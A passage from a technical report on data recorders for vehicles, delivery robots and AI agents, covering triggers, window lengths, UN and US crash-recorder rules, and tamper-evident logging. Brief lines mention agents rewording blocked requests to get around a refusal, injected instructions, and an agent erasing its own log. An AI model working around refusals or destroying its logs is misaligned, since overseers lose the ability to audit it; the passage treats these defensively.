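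Takeovers also come late. In May 2026, Britain's Department for Transport gave a UN working group material from a crash investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the first alert to the driver lasted 5 seconds, the second lasted 8, and the third included an instruction to put hands on the wheel. If the alerts followed one another directly, the third began 13 seconds after the first began. The recorder should therefore also start recording at the first alert or takeover request, because if the driver never responds, there is no takeover to trigger it.

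### Merging repeated triggers

One persistent fault can fire the same trigger hundreds of times. Suppose the recorder keeps 10 seconds on either side of each rejection, and the delivery robot's policy proposes a turn into a wall for 30 seconds. At 20 steps a second, the monitor rejects 600 actions. Saving a separate 20-second window for each would take 72 gigabytes at the earlier rate of 6 megabytes a second. Together, the windows span 50 seconds, which would take 300 megabytes to save once.

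The simplest remedy is to trigger a recording only when the verdict changes from pass to reject. That reduces the 600 triggers to one, but it fails if the verdict keeps changing. In an unlatched system, the robot may stop, regain its margin, set off again and have another action rejected three seconds later. The recorder can extend the current recording whenever a new trigger arrives within a set gap, such as 10 seconds, or it can rearm the trigger only after the margin has stayed well above the limit for some time.

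Merged recordings need a maximum length. If the robot repeated its stop-and-start cycle for an hour, the merged recording would contain an hour of images, or about 22 gigabytes. The recorder could keep images for the first two minutes and then store only the small fields, such as actions and scores. Keeping the beginning usually makes sense because it is closest to the onset, when behaviour first departed from normal. A short sample from the end would show whether the fault had changed.

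A rate limit caps the number of full recordings, for example at three an hour for each monitor. Each monitor should have its own limit, because a faulty novelty detector could use up a shared one before the stopping-distance monitor rejected anything. Collisions should be exempt from the limit, and the recorder should lock their data so that later events cannot overwrite it. The conditions for locking data in crash recorders are still under discussion. In April 2026, OICA and CLEPA proposed clarifications for rollovers and for events involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

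The recorder should keep a small entry for every rejection, whatever it does with the images. These entries preserve the number of rejections and help separate unrelated faults that happened close together. For example, if a pedestrian steps out eight seconds after a glare-related rejection, a 10-second gap rule puts both events in one recording.

For software agents, a recorder can group rejections by task and target instead of by time, which is a poor basis because one step may take a second and the next several minutes. Five blocked attempts to delete the same file would form one incident, even if the agent read other documents between them. The recorder should still keep the text of all five requests, since changes in wording may show that the agent was trying to get around the refusal.

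### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

The regulation cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period.

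The DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. Time-stamped events are short entries that give the time of a change, such as the moment the automated system took control. Time-series data are repeated measurements from around a trigger. The working group's April 2026 guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' summary, names the activation and deactivation of a driving feature, exits from its permitted operating conditions, and fallback responses among the time-stamped events. Chen and Hynd's earlier list for the British government is more detailed:

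- whether the automated system was in control;
- the start of an emergency manoeuvre and the change to a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop;
- a request for the user to take over, and any action to prevent a takeover that the system judged unsafe;
- a detected collision;
- a severe failure of the driving system, its sensors or the vehicle;
- a fallback that the system started, or an unexpected handover.

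These entries can establish who was driving and when a fallback began, but they don't record every rejected action. For example, the list doesn't require an entry when an internal safety filter reduces the policy's proposed speed without starting a fallback or emergency manoeuvre.

The trigger matters more for time-series data, which include vehicle dynamics and sensor information. The guidance gives collisions as its example of a triggering event. OICA and CLEPA say that the regulation's thresholds build on the triggers of existing crash recorders. In January 2026 they had asked for clarification of that link for buses and lorries with airbags, in *DSSAD* (2026). Chen and Hynd (2025) also gave a fallback as an example of a triggering event. If only collisions count, a system with a learned controller saves detailed data when a fallback fails but may save none when it succeeds.

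A correction to the draft in April 2026 made it mandatory to record images from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says that the group responsible for crash recorders and DSSAD had agreed to the change. The adopted text combines ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 with the June amendments in WP.29-199-07, which changed the fallback requirements and the data-recording specifications, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. Engineers should take exact trigger definitions from those two documents, because they are more recent than the guidance and the April correction.

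### The dispute over near misses

A collision trigger does not record near misses. Regulators have been trying to decide whether the DSSAD should record these as well. The European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

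A trigger based on time to collision can record ordinary stops and miss tailgating. Suppose a car brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared to stop 2 metres behind a queue. When it has slowed to 2.8 metres per second, it is 4 metres from the queue and its time to collision is 1.4 seconds, so a threshold of 1.5 seconds would start a recording during this ordinary stop. A car that follows another at 30 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres has an infinite time to collision as long as the speeds match, although its driver could not react in time if the car in front braked. Requiring a minimum speed would exclude many ordinary stops, and a separate limit on following distance would catch the tailgating.

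GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the papers in the debate. Britain submitted one on near misses in January 2025. In September, the Commission and the German research company fka analysed scenarios for a "Euclidean" time to collision. The name suggests a measure based on the straight-line distance between road users, which would also suit vehicles on crossing paths. CLEPA and OICA filed their position on the proposed trigger on 31 October, and the Commission filed its proposal to define and apply one on 5 November. Both were up for discussion at a subgroup meeting listed for 6 November. SAE, an engineering standards body, sent comments on thresholds later that month. On 2 December the Commission submitted two more papers, one of which covered Euclidean and predicted times to collision.

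The industry's clearest argument against sensitive triggers, made in its later paper on heavy vehicles, is that they fire when there has been no crash and make long-term storage impractical. The queue example shows that the same objection applies to a time-to-collision trigger. However, rate limits and a separate storage allowance could contain storage use, so the objection is a better reason to choose the threshold carefully than to leave out near misses.

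A vehicle has to detect an object before it can calculate a time to collision. If its cameras miss a cyclist, it can pass within centimetres of them and record nothing. A manufacturer with poor perception software could therefore report fewer near misses than a competitor with good software. Regulators would need an independent check, such as footage from roadside cameras, before using the totals to compare the two fleets.

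By its May 2026 session, the working group had not settled whether a near miss should start a recording. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March the group left near misses to a second phase of work and concluded that it still had to clarify the concepts and what they would contribute to safety. In May its members agreed that the group on automated driving systems should direct future DSSAD work. The group scheduled its 33rd session for 6 to 8 October 2026 in Berlin, with second-phase DSSAD documents on the agenda. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the second-phase schedule sets a milestone for proposed amendments at the end of October 2027 and a final milestone a year later. A near-miss trigger is therefore unlikely to become binding soon.

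### Baseline windows

Even perfect triggers would give investigators a biased sample, because they record only moments when something happened. Suppose the operator of a delivery fleet examines 100 rejection windows and finds glare in 60 of them. Glare might cause most of the rejections, or it might simply be common. The table shows two fleets that would produce the same 100 windows over 1,000 hours of operation.

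| | Glare in 50% of operation | Glare in 5% of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with glare | 500 | 50 |
| Hours without glare | 500 | 950 |
| Rejections per hour with glare | 60/500 = 0.12 | 60/50 = 1.20 |
| Rejections per hour without glare | 40/500 = 0.08 | 40/950 = 0.042 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.5 | 28.5 |

If p is the share of rejection windows with glare and q is the share of all operating time with glare, the ratio is

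(p/q) / ((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The triggered log gives p but not q. If p is 60 per cent and glare is present 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1, so glare makes no difference to the rejection rate. If glare is present 80 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to about 0.38, so rejections are less frequent in glare than without it.

The difference affects what the operator should do. If glare causes the whole increase, a perfect sunshade would prevent about 20 of the 100 rejections in the first fleet and about 58 in the second. More triggered recordings would make the estimate of p more precise, but the operator could never tell from them which of the two fleets it has.

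The remedy is to save baseline windows at random times, whether or not anything has happened. One 20-second window per operating hour would add about 120 megabytes for the delivery robot, or roughly half a per cent of the hour's data. If 5 of 100 baseline windows contain glare, a 95 per cent confidence interval for q runs from about 2 to 11 per cent, which puts the ratio between 12 and 74. If 20 of 400 contain glare, the interval narrows to about 3 to 8 per cent and the ratio to between 17 and 49. The ratio ranges treat the 60 per cent as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but either sample would still rule out the first fleet.

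A fleet of 50 robots working eight hours a day could collect 400 baseline windows in one day, but they would all come from the same day's weather, so it would be better to spread them over several weeks. The times should be random, because a robot might always be at its depot on the hour. The recorder should also keep baseline windows that overlap a rejection, since q is a share of all operation. If engineers deliberately sample some periods more often, such as winter mornings, they must record the sampling rate and give those windows less weight.

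Some background information is small enough to log continuously. If the robot stored image brightness once a second, for example, investigators could estimate the hours of glare without baseline images. This works only for conditions the engineers anticipated, whereas a baseline image can also show things nobody had decided to measure, such as wet leaves or a new kind of road marking. Investigators can use the activation and deactivation times in a DSSAD to work out how long the automated system was driving. That is enough to calculate rejections or collisions per hour, but not to compare the rates with and without glare.

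Rate limits can bring the bias back. If the recorder keeps only three rejection windows an hour, a sunny hour with 30 rejections counts no more than a cloudy hour with three. Investigators can use the small entries for the discarded rejections to correct for this, giving each of the sunny hour's three saved windows a weight of ten.

A high ratio still doesn't prove that glare is the cause. Low sun coincides with the morning and evening rush, when pavements are crowded and pedestrians are more likely to step in front of a robot. Investigators can compare rejection and baseline windows from the same streets and times of day, with similar numbers of pedestrians. If the ratio falls from 28.5 to near 1 in that comparison, the crowds are a better explanation than the sun.

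## How much time to keep before and after

The delivery robot's engineers have to choose how much data to keep from before and after a trigger, such as a rejected action. These two periods make up the context window. In one incident, glare reached the robot's camera nine seconds before a monitor rejected an action. If the recorder had kept only the last five seconds before the rejection, an investigator would have seen the robot already driving in glare, with no normal driving to compare it with.

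### The ring buffer step by step

The delivery robot's ring buffer has 400 slots, one for each control step in 20 seconds. Each record takes about 202 kilobytes, with 200 for a losslessly compressed camera frame and 2 for the laser scan and other fields, so the whole buffer takes about 81 megabytes. The record of step *n* goes into slot *n* mod 400, the remainder when *n* is divided by 400.

1. The recorder writes continuously. Step 48,211 goes into slot 211 and overwrites step 47,811, which is 20 seconds older.
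2. At step 48,212 a monitor rejects an action. The recorder marks this step as time zero and freezes the ring, which now holds steps 47,812 to 48,211.
3. The next 200 records, which cover ten seconds, go into a separate area of memory.
4. The recorder copies all 600 records to permanent storage, adds a marker that the file is complete, and locks the file.
5. The recorder frees the ring and starts filling it again.

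If a trigger came soon after the last step, the ring would be nearly empty. A second ring that takes over when the first freezes would solve this, but it would double the memory needed.

Ring buffers usually sit in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, describes car recorders designed on the assumption that a crash has cut off the main battery, with one or more capacitors supplying the energy to finish the transfer. The delivery robot has far more data to save. If its permanent storage accepts 40 megabytes a second, a full window takes three seconds to copy. The robot should start copying the history at the moment of the trigger, because a car might crush the battery during the ten seconds of follow-up.

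Writing all data straight to permanent storage would protect it from power loss, but repeated writing wears out flash memory. GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2026 proposal that addresses this wear in lorries and buses. The proposal, under UN Regulation No. 169 on heavy-vehicle recorders, would let a recorder hold the data from one of its triggers in volatile memory and make a permanent copy only if another trigger fired or someone switched the vehicle off. This would reduce wear in vehicles that stop often, but a power failure before the copy would destroy the data.

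### Overlapping triggers and a full memory

If a second rejection comes six seconds after the first, the delivery robot's recorder extends the open window by six seconds and marks both triggers in it.

Car recorders keep separate records and link them. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for car and van recorders, *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), defines a multi-event crash as two or more events that begin within five seconds of each other. The recorder stores the time between the first and second events to a tenth of a second, so an investigator can place both records on one timeline. A draft amendment of 27 August 2026, UNECE's *UN R160* (2026), would add emergency braking as a trigger with its own rules, and includes a provision for events that overlap within 300 milliseconds.

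The regulation also requires a recorder to have room for at least three events. When storage is full, a new event replaces the oldest one, unless the manufacturer has chosen a different order and told the authorities. The recorder locks an event if an airbag deploys, and data from a deployment always take priority over unlocked data. A recorder with room for only three events cannot save a fourth if all three are locked.

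Room for three events may be enough for a car, but the delivery robot might save 50 windows a day. It needs to upload them at the depot and unlock each file only after the server confirms it has a good copy. If the storage fills up on the road, overwriting the oldest files would lose the start of a persistent fault. The robot could instead delete windows from the middle of a long series triggered by the same monitor.

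### How far back to reach

The history has to start before the onset, the moment when the policy or its inputs began to depart from normal. It should also include a few seconds of normal behaviour on the same street and in the same light. If the robot weaves slightly every two seconds when nothing is wrong, an investigator needs to see several of these cycles before treating a weave as a symptom.

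The delay from onset to rejection varies from case to case. As an illustration, assume that it follows an exponential distribution with a mean μ of 8 seconds. A history of *H* seconds then contains the onset in a share of cases equal to

1 − e^(−*H*/μ).

The share is 46 per cent for 5 seconds of history and 92 per cent for 20 seconds. Replacing *H* with *H* − 5 gives the share when the history must also include 5 seconds of normal behaviour.

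| History | Onset included | Onset and 5 s of normal behaviour | Memory for the ring | Storage per day, 50 windows with 10 s of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 46% | 0% | 20 MB | 3.0 GB |
| 10 s | 71% | 46% | 40 MB | 4.0 GB |
| 20 s | 92% | 85% | 81 MB | 6.1 GB |
| 30 s | 98% | 96% | 121 MB | 8.1 GB |
| 60 s | over 99% | over 99% | 242 MB | 14.1 GB |

Every extra 5.5 seconds halves the share of missed onsets, so the first few extra seconds help the most. Going from 5 to 10 seconds catches the onset in another 25 per cent of cases and adds a gigabyte of data a day. Going from 20 to 30 seconds catches it in another 6 per cent and adds two gigabytes a day.

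The operator has to estimate the mean delay from real incidents, and short recordings make it seem too low. If the true mean is 8 seconds but the recorder keeps only 5, the operator never sees the longer delays. The delays that fit into the recording average just 2.2 seconds, so 5 seconds would seem more than long enough. A better estimate adds up the observed delays, plus 5 seconds for every recording without an onset, since those delays were at least that long, and divides the total by the number of onsets seen. With enough recordings, this gives the correct mean of 8 seconds, but only if the delays are exponential. Saving an occasional window with several minutes of history is safer because the operator can then measure the long delays directly.

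The monitor's design can set a minimum length for the history. The runway monitor from He and colleagues waits for a heading error to persist for about ten seconds before it raises an alarm, so a five-second history would miss the start of the error. An early trigger lets the same buffer reach further back. If a rising novelty score starts the recording four seconds before the rejection, a 20-second ring buffer reaches back to 24 seconds before the rejection, and the share of captured onsets rises from 92 to 95 per cent.

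### How long to keep recording afterwards

The follow-up has to cover the fallback and its result. The delivery robot takes about one second to brake from 1.5 metres per second, so two seconds of follow-up would show that the brakes worked. It might not show whether stopping was a good idea, because the robot could stop in a cycle lane and be hit by a bicycle six seconds later.

The policy's proposals during the fallback are also useful, even though the robot does not carry them out. If the policy keeps proposing a turn into the wall while the robot stands still, the fault continued after the rejection. If its proposals return to normal as soon as a cloud covers the sun, glare becomes a more likely explanation.

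A fixed ten seconds is too short for some fallbacks. In Zhong and colleagues' design, for example, the last resort is a call to an operator, who could take minutes to answer. The recorder can instead continue until the robot has driven normally for five seconds, with a limit of perhaps two minutes. UN Regulation No. 160 also uses a condition to define the end of a crash, which comes when the change of speed within 20 milliseconds drops to 0.8 kilometres per hour or less, or when the airbag unit's crash detection resets.

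Car recorders keep very little data after a collision. Under the same regulation, the record of the car's change of speed stops no later than 250 milliseconds after time zero. Investigators can learn more by examining the wreck, but they have no wreck to examine after a successful fallback. Automatic emergency braking overrides a driver much as a monitor overrides a policy. For these events, the UN subgroup working on the amendments agreed in March to keep data from 2.5 seconds before the trigger to 2.5 seconds after it, according to UNECE's *Subgroup on EDR* (2026).

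That is long enough to record a car braking to a stop in town. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 9 metres per second squared stops in about 1.6 seconds. If the same car braked from a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, it would still be moving at 7.5 metres per second when the recording ended, so the record would not show whether it stopped in time. A collision violent enough to fire the crash trigger would produce its own record, but a lighter collision might not.

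### The storage sum

At 20 records a second, the delivery robot produces 4.04 megabytes a second. A window covering the 20 seconds before a rejected action and the 10 seconds after it takes 121 megabytes, so 50 windows a day take about 6 gigabytes. Recording continuously for an eight-hour day would take 116 gigabytes. A 64-gigabyte memory card would hold ten days of windows but less than four and a half hours of continuous data. If the card tolerates 1,000 complete rewrites, continuous recording would wear it out in about 18 months of daily use, while saving only the windows would take nearly 30 years to do so.

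The number of triggers affects total storage much more than the length of the window does. Doubling every window to 60 seconds would add 6 gigabytes a day. A novelty threshold that fires by chance 72 times an hour would produce 576 windows a day and take up to 70 gigabytes. An operator who is short of storage should therefore correct the triggers before shortening the history.

A language-model agent records mostly text, which takes so little space that storage is rarely a reason to keep only a window of the record. A task of 200 steps with 20 kilobytes of text each takes 4 megabytes, about as much as the robot records in one second. A window could also miss the cause of a rejection, because a malicious instruction may have entered the agent's context a hundred steps before the first rejected action. If the operator wants to limit how much private information is kept, the window should be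 measured in steps rather than time.

### A continuous log between the windows

Lengthening the window is an inefficient way to catch slow faults. Suppose that four-fifths of the delays have a mean of 4 seconds and the rest, perhaps from dirt building up on the lens, have a mean of 24. The overall mean is still 8 seconds, and a 20-second history still captures about 91 per cent of onsets. But a 60-second history would miss about 1.6 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent under the simple exponential.

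A continuous low-rate log can cover these cases with little storage. The robot could store its actions, scores and margins at every step, at 500 bytes a step, and a 10-kilobyte thumbnail image once a second. That comes to 20 kilobytes a second, or about 0.6 gigabytes in eight hours. Together with the 50 high-rate windows, the robot would store 6.6 gigabytes a day, less than 6 per cent of the total for continuous high-rate recording. If dirt has built up for an hour, the log would show the novelty score rising slowly and the thumbnails would show the smear. The investigator could not rerun the policy on thumbnails, but could find out roughly when to start looking.

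If even the small fields are too much to store at every step, the recorder can store them once a second. It should then keep the lowest margin and the highest novelty score from each second, because an ordinary sample could miss a dip or spike that lasts only a few steps.

The ring can also mix frame rates. For example, it could hold every frame from the last 5 seconds and two frames a second from the 55 seconds before that. The images would cover a full minute in 42 megabytes, about half as much as 20 seconds at the full rate. This works well for visible changes such as glare, but badly for a policy with a memory, because rebuilding the policy's hidden state requires every frame.

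### The US rule: from 5 seconds to 20

The best-documented dispute over window length concerns the US rule for crash recorders, 49 CFR Part 563. The rule sets minimum standards for recorders that manufacturers choose to install. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have a recorder that complies. In 2004 the agency proposed requiring 8 seconds of pre-crash data. After public comments it settled on 5 seconds at two samples a second, partly to avoid overloading the recorder's processor.

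In 2015 Congress ordered the agency to study how long the recording should be, and researchers at Virginia Tech did the work in two phases. They first looked at existing recordings of three common types of crash. The recorder had missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of road departures. Because these recordings covered only 5 seconds, the researchers could not tell from them how much more time was needed. They therefore turned to two earlier studies in which instrumented cars had recorded ordinary driving continuously. The table shows how long the drivers' actions lasted.

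| Situation | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end: time to closest approach | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection: approach and crossing | 12.6–15.1 s | 16.0–18.6 s |
| Road departure: drift out of lane to recovery | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

In December 2024 the agency chose 20 seconds at ten samples a second, reasoning that this would cover 90 per cent of cases in all three groups. Without intersections, it notes, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. In the rule's discussion of benefits, the agency also says that 5 seconds captures less than 1 per cent of the total intersection event time. That figure makes sense as the share of intersection events that fit entirely within 5 seconds, but it cannot be a share of total time, since 5 seconds is a third of a 15-second crossing.

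The higher sampling rate makes it easier to catch brief actions. If a driver mistakenly presses the accelerator to the floor for a quarter of a second, a recorder that takes a sample every half-second has only a 50 per cent chance of catching it. At ten samples a second, at least two samples will show the pedal down. However, the rule still allows a large timing error relative to the crash, since a sample labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. The higher rate helps investigators put the driver's actions in order, but it does not by itself establish how long before the impact they happened.

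Manufacturers and engineers objected to the extra recording time. SAE, the engineering standards body, argued that the added seconds would almost always show a car driving steadily, and that the study had measured driver behaviour rather than what investigators need to find the cause of a crash. It also pointed out that some of the older recorders could miss steering movements of less than 16 degrees. General Motors, which had already extended its own recordings to 8 seconds, considered that more than enough. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) summarises a later petition in which SAE added that 20 seconds would capture speculative actions unrelated to the crash, threaten drivers' privacy and mislead investigators who had no evidence from the scene.

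NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so a record of how the driver's actions began is evidence about the cause. It added that, in the continuous driving data, anti-lock brakes had activated 2 to 9 seconds before a crash. On privacy, it said that the recorders do not store personally identifiable data and that a 2015 law makes the data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee.

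Neither side tested the disputed question of how often the extra seconds change an investigator's conclusion. Some first-phase recordings contained 8 seconds of data, but the researchers cut them to 5 to match the others. SAE was right that these recordings could have shown whether the earlier data changed the reconstruction. The study establishes that 5 seconds of data often misses the start of what the driver did. Its support for recording 20 seconds is weaker, because the long intersection times include the whole approach, most of which may be uneventful. An investigator would still need data from the approach to know whether a driver slowed for a red light.

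The companies also disagreed with the agency about how much more data the hardware would have to store. The rule raises the number of samples from 11 to 201 for each of seven measurements: speed, accelerator, brake, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering. Only the first three are compulsory. The agency estimated the additional data at 1.33 kilobytes per crash, which is less than 1 per cent of the size of one of the delivery robot's images. General Motors calculated that each of its records would grow from 720 to 8,260 bytes. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from General Motors' preference for recording all 46 of its pre-crash measurements at the new rate, which the rule does not require.

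Manufacturers also warned that longer writing times would need larger capacitors, which might not fit in the airbag module. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, estimated an average cost increase of $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. The agency estimated $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, including development.

The new requirements were due to apply from September 2027. After petitions from the alliance, SAE and Fiat Chrysler's US company, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed them in May 2026 but kept the 20-second recording period and the rate of ten samples per second. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032. The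 agency expects the delay to save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. NHTSA answered that manufacturers might switch off their recorders, which the law permits, if they had to comply sooner, and investigators would then get no data from those vehicles.

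For a car with a learned controller, the longer recording will help less than one might expect from the numbers, because none of the seven measurements shows what the policy proposed or which monitor responded. NHTSA ruled additional data outside the scope of the change. The Center for Auto Safety, another campaign group, had commented that long recordings could be especially useful for data that Part 563 leaves out, such as the gradual degradation of a sensor. The delivery robot needs its continuous log for that kind of fault.

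### Warnings from ten minutes earlier

UN Regulation No. 160 still requires only 5 seconds of most pre-crash data, at two samples a second, but some proposed amendments would record warnings to the driver from much further back. UNECE's *UN R160* describes a proposal to record drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision. The proposed window is 240 seconds for distraction warnings and for driver-monitoring warnings from systems that assist with both steering and speed. A driver may become drowsy long before drifting out of the lane, so a 5-second record could easily miss the only warning.

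These intervals are practical because a warning takes little space to store. Sampling a warning light twice a second for ten minutes would produce 1,201 values, but a recorder can store the time since the last warning as a single number between 0 and 600. Regulators have disagreed about what else to record. One version includes a count of the warnings, while UNECE's *UN R160* replaces the count for distraction warnings with the warning's status and the time since the system issued it. The second version is simpler, but investigators could not use it to tell a driver who ignored eight warnings from one who received a single warning.

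The delivery robot could use the same method for its monitors. With each window, it could save the number of times the novelty score passed 0.75 in the previous ten minutes, the highest score in that period and the time since the score last passed 0.75. An investigator could then tell whether the glare was new or the camera had already been having problems.

The long intervals are not yet binding. According to UNECE, the subgroup sent competing texts on drowsiness and distraction warnings to its parent body in March, and the industry and Britain still disagreed about the intervals and sampling rates for driver-assistance data. The industry wanted the amendments to apply from 2031, while the European Commission wanted 2029. The August draft uses the industry's date, with a transition from September 2031 to September 2033.

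## Keeping the record complete, ordered and trustworthy

The delivery robot takes an action every 50 milliseconds, so if the clocks on two of its computers differ by 100 milliseconds, their logs are misaligned by two control steps. A response can then appear to come before the fault that caused it.

### Clocks and order

Suppose one computer reads the laser scanner and another runs the monitors, and the second computer's clock is 100 milliseconds slow. The scanner freezes at 16:42:07.300. One step later, at 07.350, the stopping-distance monitor rejects an action because its distance reading is out of date, but the log entry is stamped 07.250. The log therefore shows the rejection 50 milliseconds before the scanner fault. An investigator might conclude that hard braking shook the scanner's cable loose, when in fact the frozen scanner caused the braking.

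Clocks drift apart on their own. A quartz clock that loses 20 millionths of a second every second falls 100 milliseconds behind in less than an hour and a half. Computers correct this by exchanging messages. The recorder sends a request at time t₁ on its own clock, the robot receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on the robot's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ on the recorder's clock. The robot's clock is then ahead by about

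((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

If the four times are 0, 104, 105 and 9 milliseconds, the robot's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead, and the messages spent a total of 8 milliseconds in transit. The formula assumes that both journeys took equally long, so the estimate could be wrong by up to half the transit time, or 4 milliseconds. If two computers' clocks are each within 4 milliseconds of the recorder's, an investigator can't use time stamps alone to order events less than 8 milliseconds apart, but can still use them to put control steps in order.

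Correcting a clock can make timestamps repeat. If the software sets a clock back by 100 milliseconds, two steps will receive times that earlier steps have already used. The step numbers still show the right order, but the recorder should log each correction and its size so that an investigator can work out the true times.

Sequence numbers can also preserve order between computers. Each component numbers its own messages, and each reply includes the number of the message it answers. A verdict on proposal 48,212 must therefore have come after that proposal, even if its time stamp is earlier. If the time stamp is 60 milliseconds earlier, the two computers' clocks differ by at least that much.

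Each step also needs separate times for measurement, decision and execution. The laser scan used to reject the robot's action was 12 milliseconds old, so the robot had travelled 1.8 centimetres by the time of the decision. The margin was only 2 centimetres below the limit, so an investigator checking the rejection would need to correct for this movement, and could not do so if the whole record had a single time.

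### How records get lost

Records from the last seconds before a power failure are especially hard to keep. When a program writes a record, the operating system usually holds it in memory and sends many records to storage together. If it does this every five seconds, a power cut can erase the records of the last 100 steps, even though the logging program has treated each one as saved. The logger can force records of rejections and collisions into storage immediately and let routine steps wait.

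Messages also disappear when the system is busy. Suppose the recorder's queue holds two seconds of data and the memory card pauses for three seconds to reorganise itself. The recorder then loses a second of data, or 20 records. Such losses tend to come when the records are most needed, because a crowded pavement gives the policy more to process, and a rejection starts both a burst of diagnostic messages and the copying of the ring buffer.

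The recorder should give the actions, scores and verdicts their own queue, so that images are lost first. At 500 bytes a step, the memory that holds two seconds of full records could hold more than 13 minutes of these small fields. When the recorder loses data, it should write an entry such as "steps 48,190 to 48,209 lost, queue full". It should also write a short entry every second to confirm that it is running. Otherwise, an investigator can't distinguish a quiet period from a recorder failure, and an operator who counts the missing hours as hours without rejections will underestimate the rejection rate.

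Storage can also fail in a crash. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) points out that each car's crash recorder works alone, so if it breaks, nobody can restore or verify its data. A checksum, a short number computed from each record, lets a reader find the damaged records and skip to the next good one. Recovering the lost data requires a second copy, preferably outside the robot.

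### A logger that the controller cannot alter

A logger that runs inside the controller's program stops when the program crashes, so the failure itself is missing from the log. A separate process can survive a software crash, and a separate computer with its own battery can also survive an electrical fault. The controller should send its messages without waiting for confirmation, because otherwise a slow memory card could delay the brakes.

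The controller should also be unable to change or delete records. A robot's policy can't alter files unless someone gives it a way to, but the software around it can destroy records by accident, for example if an update reformats the disk or a clean-up routine deletes old files when storage is full. A language-model agent may be able to delete files itself. If told to free disk space, it could erase its own log because the log was large. The component that checks tool calls should therefore write the log, using an account that the agent's credentials cannot access.

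Separate storage is of limited use if the learned controller supplies everything in it. The recorder should take measurements directly from the sensors, verdicts from the monitors and commands from the motor controller. The proposed action has to come from the policy, but the monitor also receives it, so the recorder can keep both copies for an investigator to compare.

Developers must also decide what a delivery robot should do when its logger fails. If it stops immediately, a faulty memory card could leave it blocking the pavement, but if it carries on, an accident could go unrecorded. A sensible compromise is for the robot to finish its current delivery at reduced speed and not start another.

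### Hash chains

A checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record deliberately can compute a new checksum to match. A hash chain makes this harder by linking each record to all the earlier ones. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i* and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, the logger computes

hᵢ = H(i ‖ rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining the values end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone changes the proposed action in record 100, its hash no longer matches the stored h₁₀₀. Replacing h₁₀₀ causes a mismatch at record 101, and so on to the end of the chain.

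Someone with full access to the file can tamper with it in two ways that the chain alone doesn't reveal. They can change record 100 and recompute every later hash, which produces a new chain with no mismatches. Or they can delete everything after record 900, because the first 900 records still form a valid chain. To expose both kinds of tampering, the logger regularly sends its latest step number and hash to someone who has no control over the log, such as an insurer or a regulator. If the insurer holds the hash of record 1,000 and the file ends at 900, the insurer can tell that records are missing.

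| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with outside anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one record | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes or reorders records in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits a record and recomputes the rest | Missed | Detected if an anchor covers the record |
| Someone removes the end of the log | Missed | Detected up to the last anchor |
| The logger never wrote the event | Missed | Missed |
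| A sensor or program supplied false data | Missed | Missed |

Anchors use little bandwidth. If the delivery robot sends a 32-byte hash every ten seconds, the hashes total about 92 kilobytes over an eight-hour day, and nobody can remove more than the last ten seconds of the log without leaving evidence. The robot could also send an anchor after every rejection.

Some developers want to make such methods standard for AI systems. In a press release for its own framework, the VeritasChain Standards Organization proposes hash chains, digital signatures and anchoring in public logs that accept only additions. It also proposes Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs until one remains. An operator can use a Merkle tree to prove that one record belongs to the log without revealing the others. For one day's log of the robot's 576,000 steps, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

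The press release also promises "completeness guarantees" for systems that generate content, meant to prove that a system did not produce a particular output. A hash alone cannot prove this. The proof would also require evidence that every output had to pass through the logger, which depends on the design of the whole system.

### Distributed ledgers

A distributed ledger extends the idea of an outside anchor by giving copies of the chain to many parties, with rules for agreeing on each addition. Guo and colleagues designed one for crashes between autonomous vehicles. They rejected the method used by Bitcoin because it takes about ten minutes to add a block of data. Their design works as follows:

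1. The vehicles in the crash send a request by short-range radio, which only nearby vehicles receive.
2. The crashed vehicles and these witnesses broadcast their locations, times, sensor histories and hashes over the mobile network.
3. A third group of vehicles, chosen from the same mobile cell, checks the data against the hashes.
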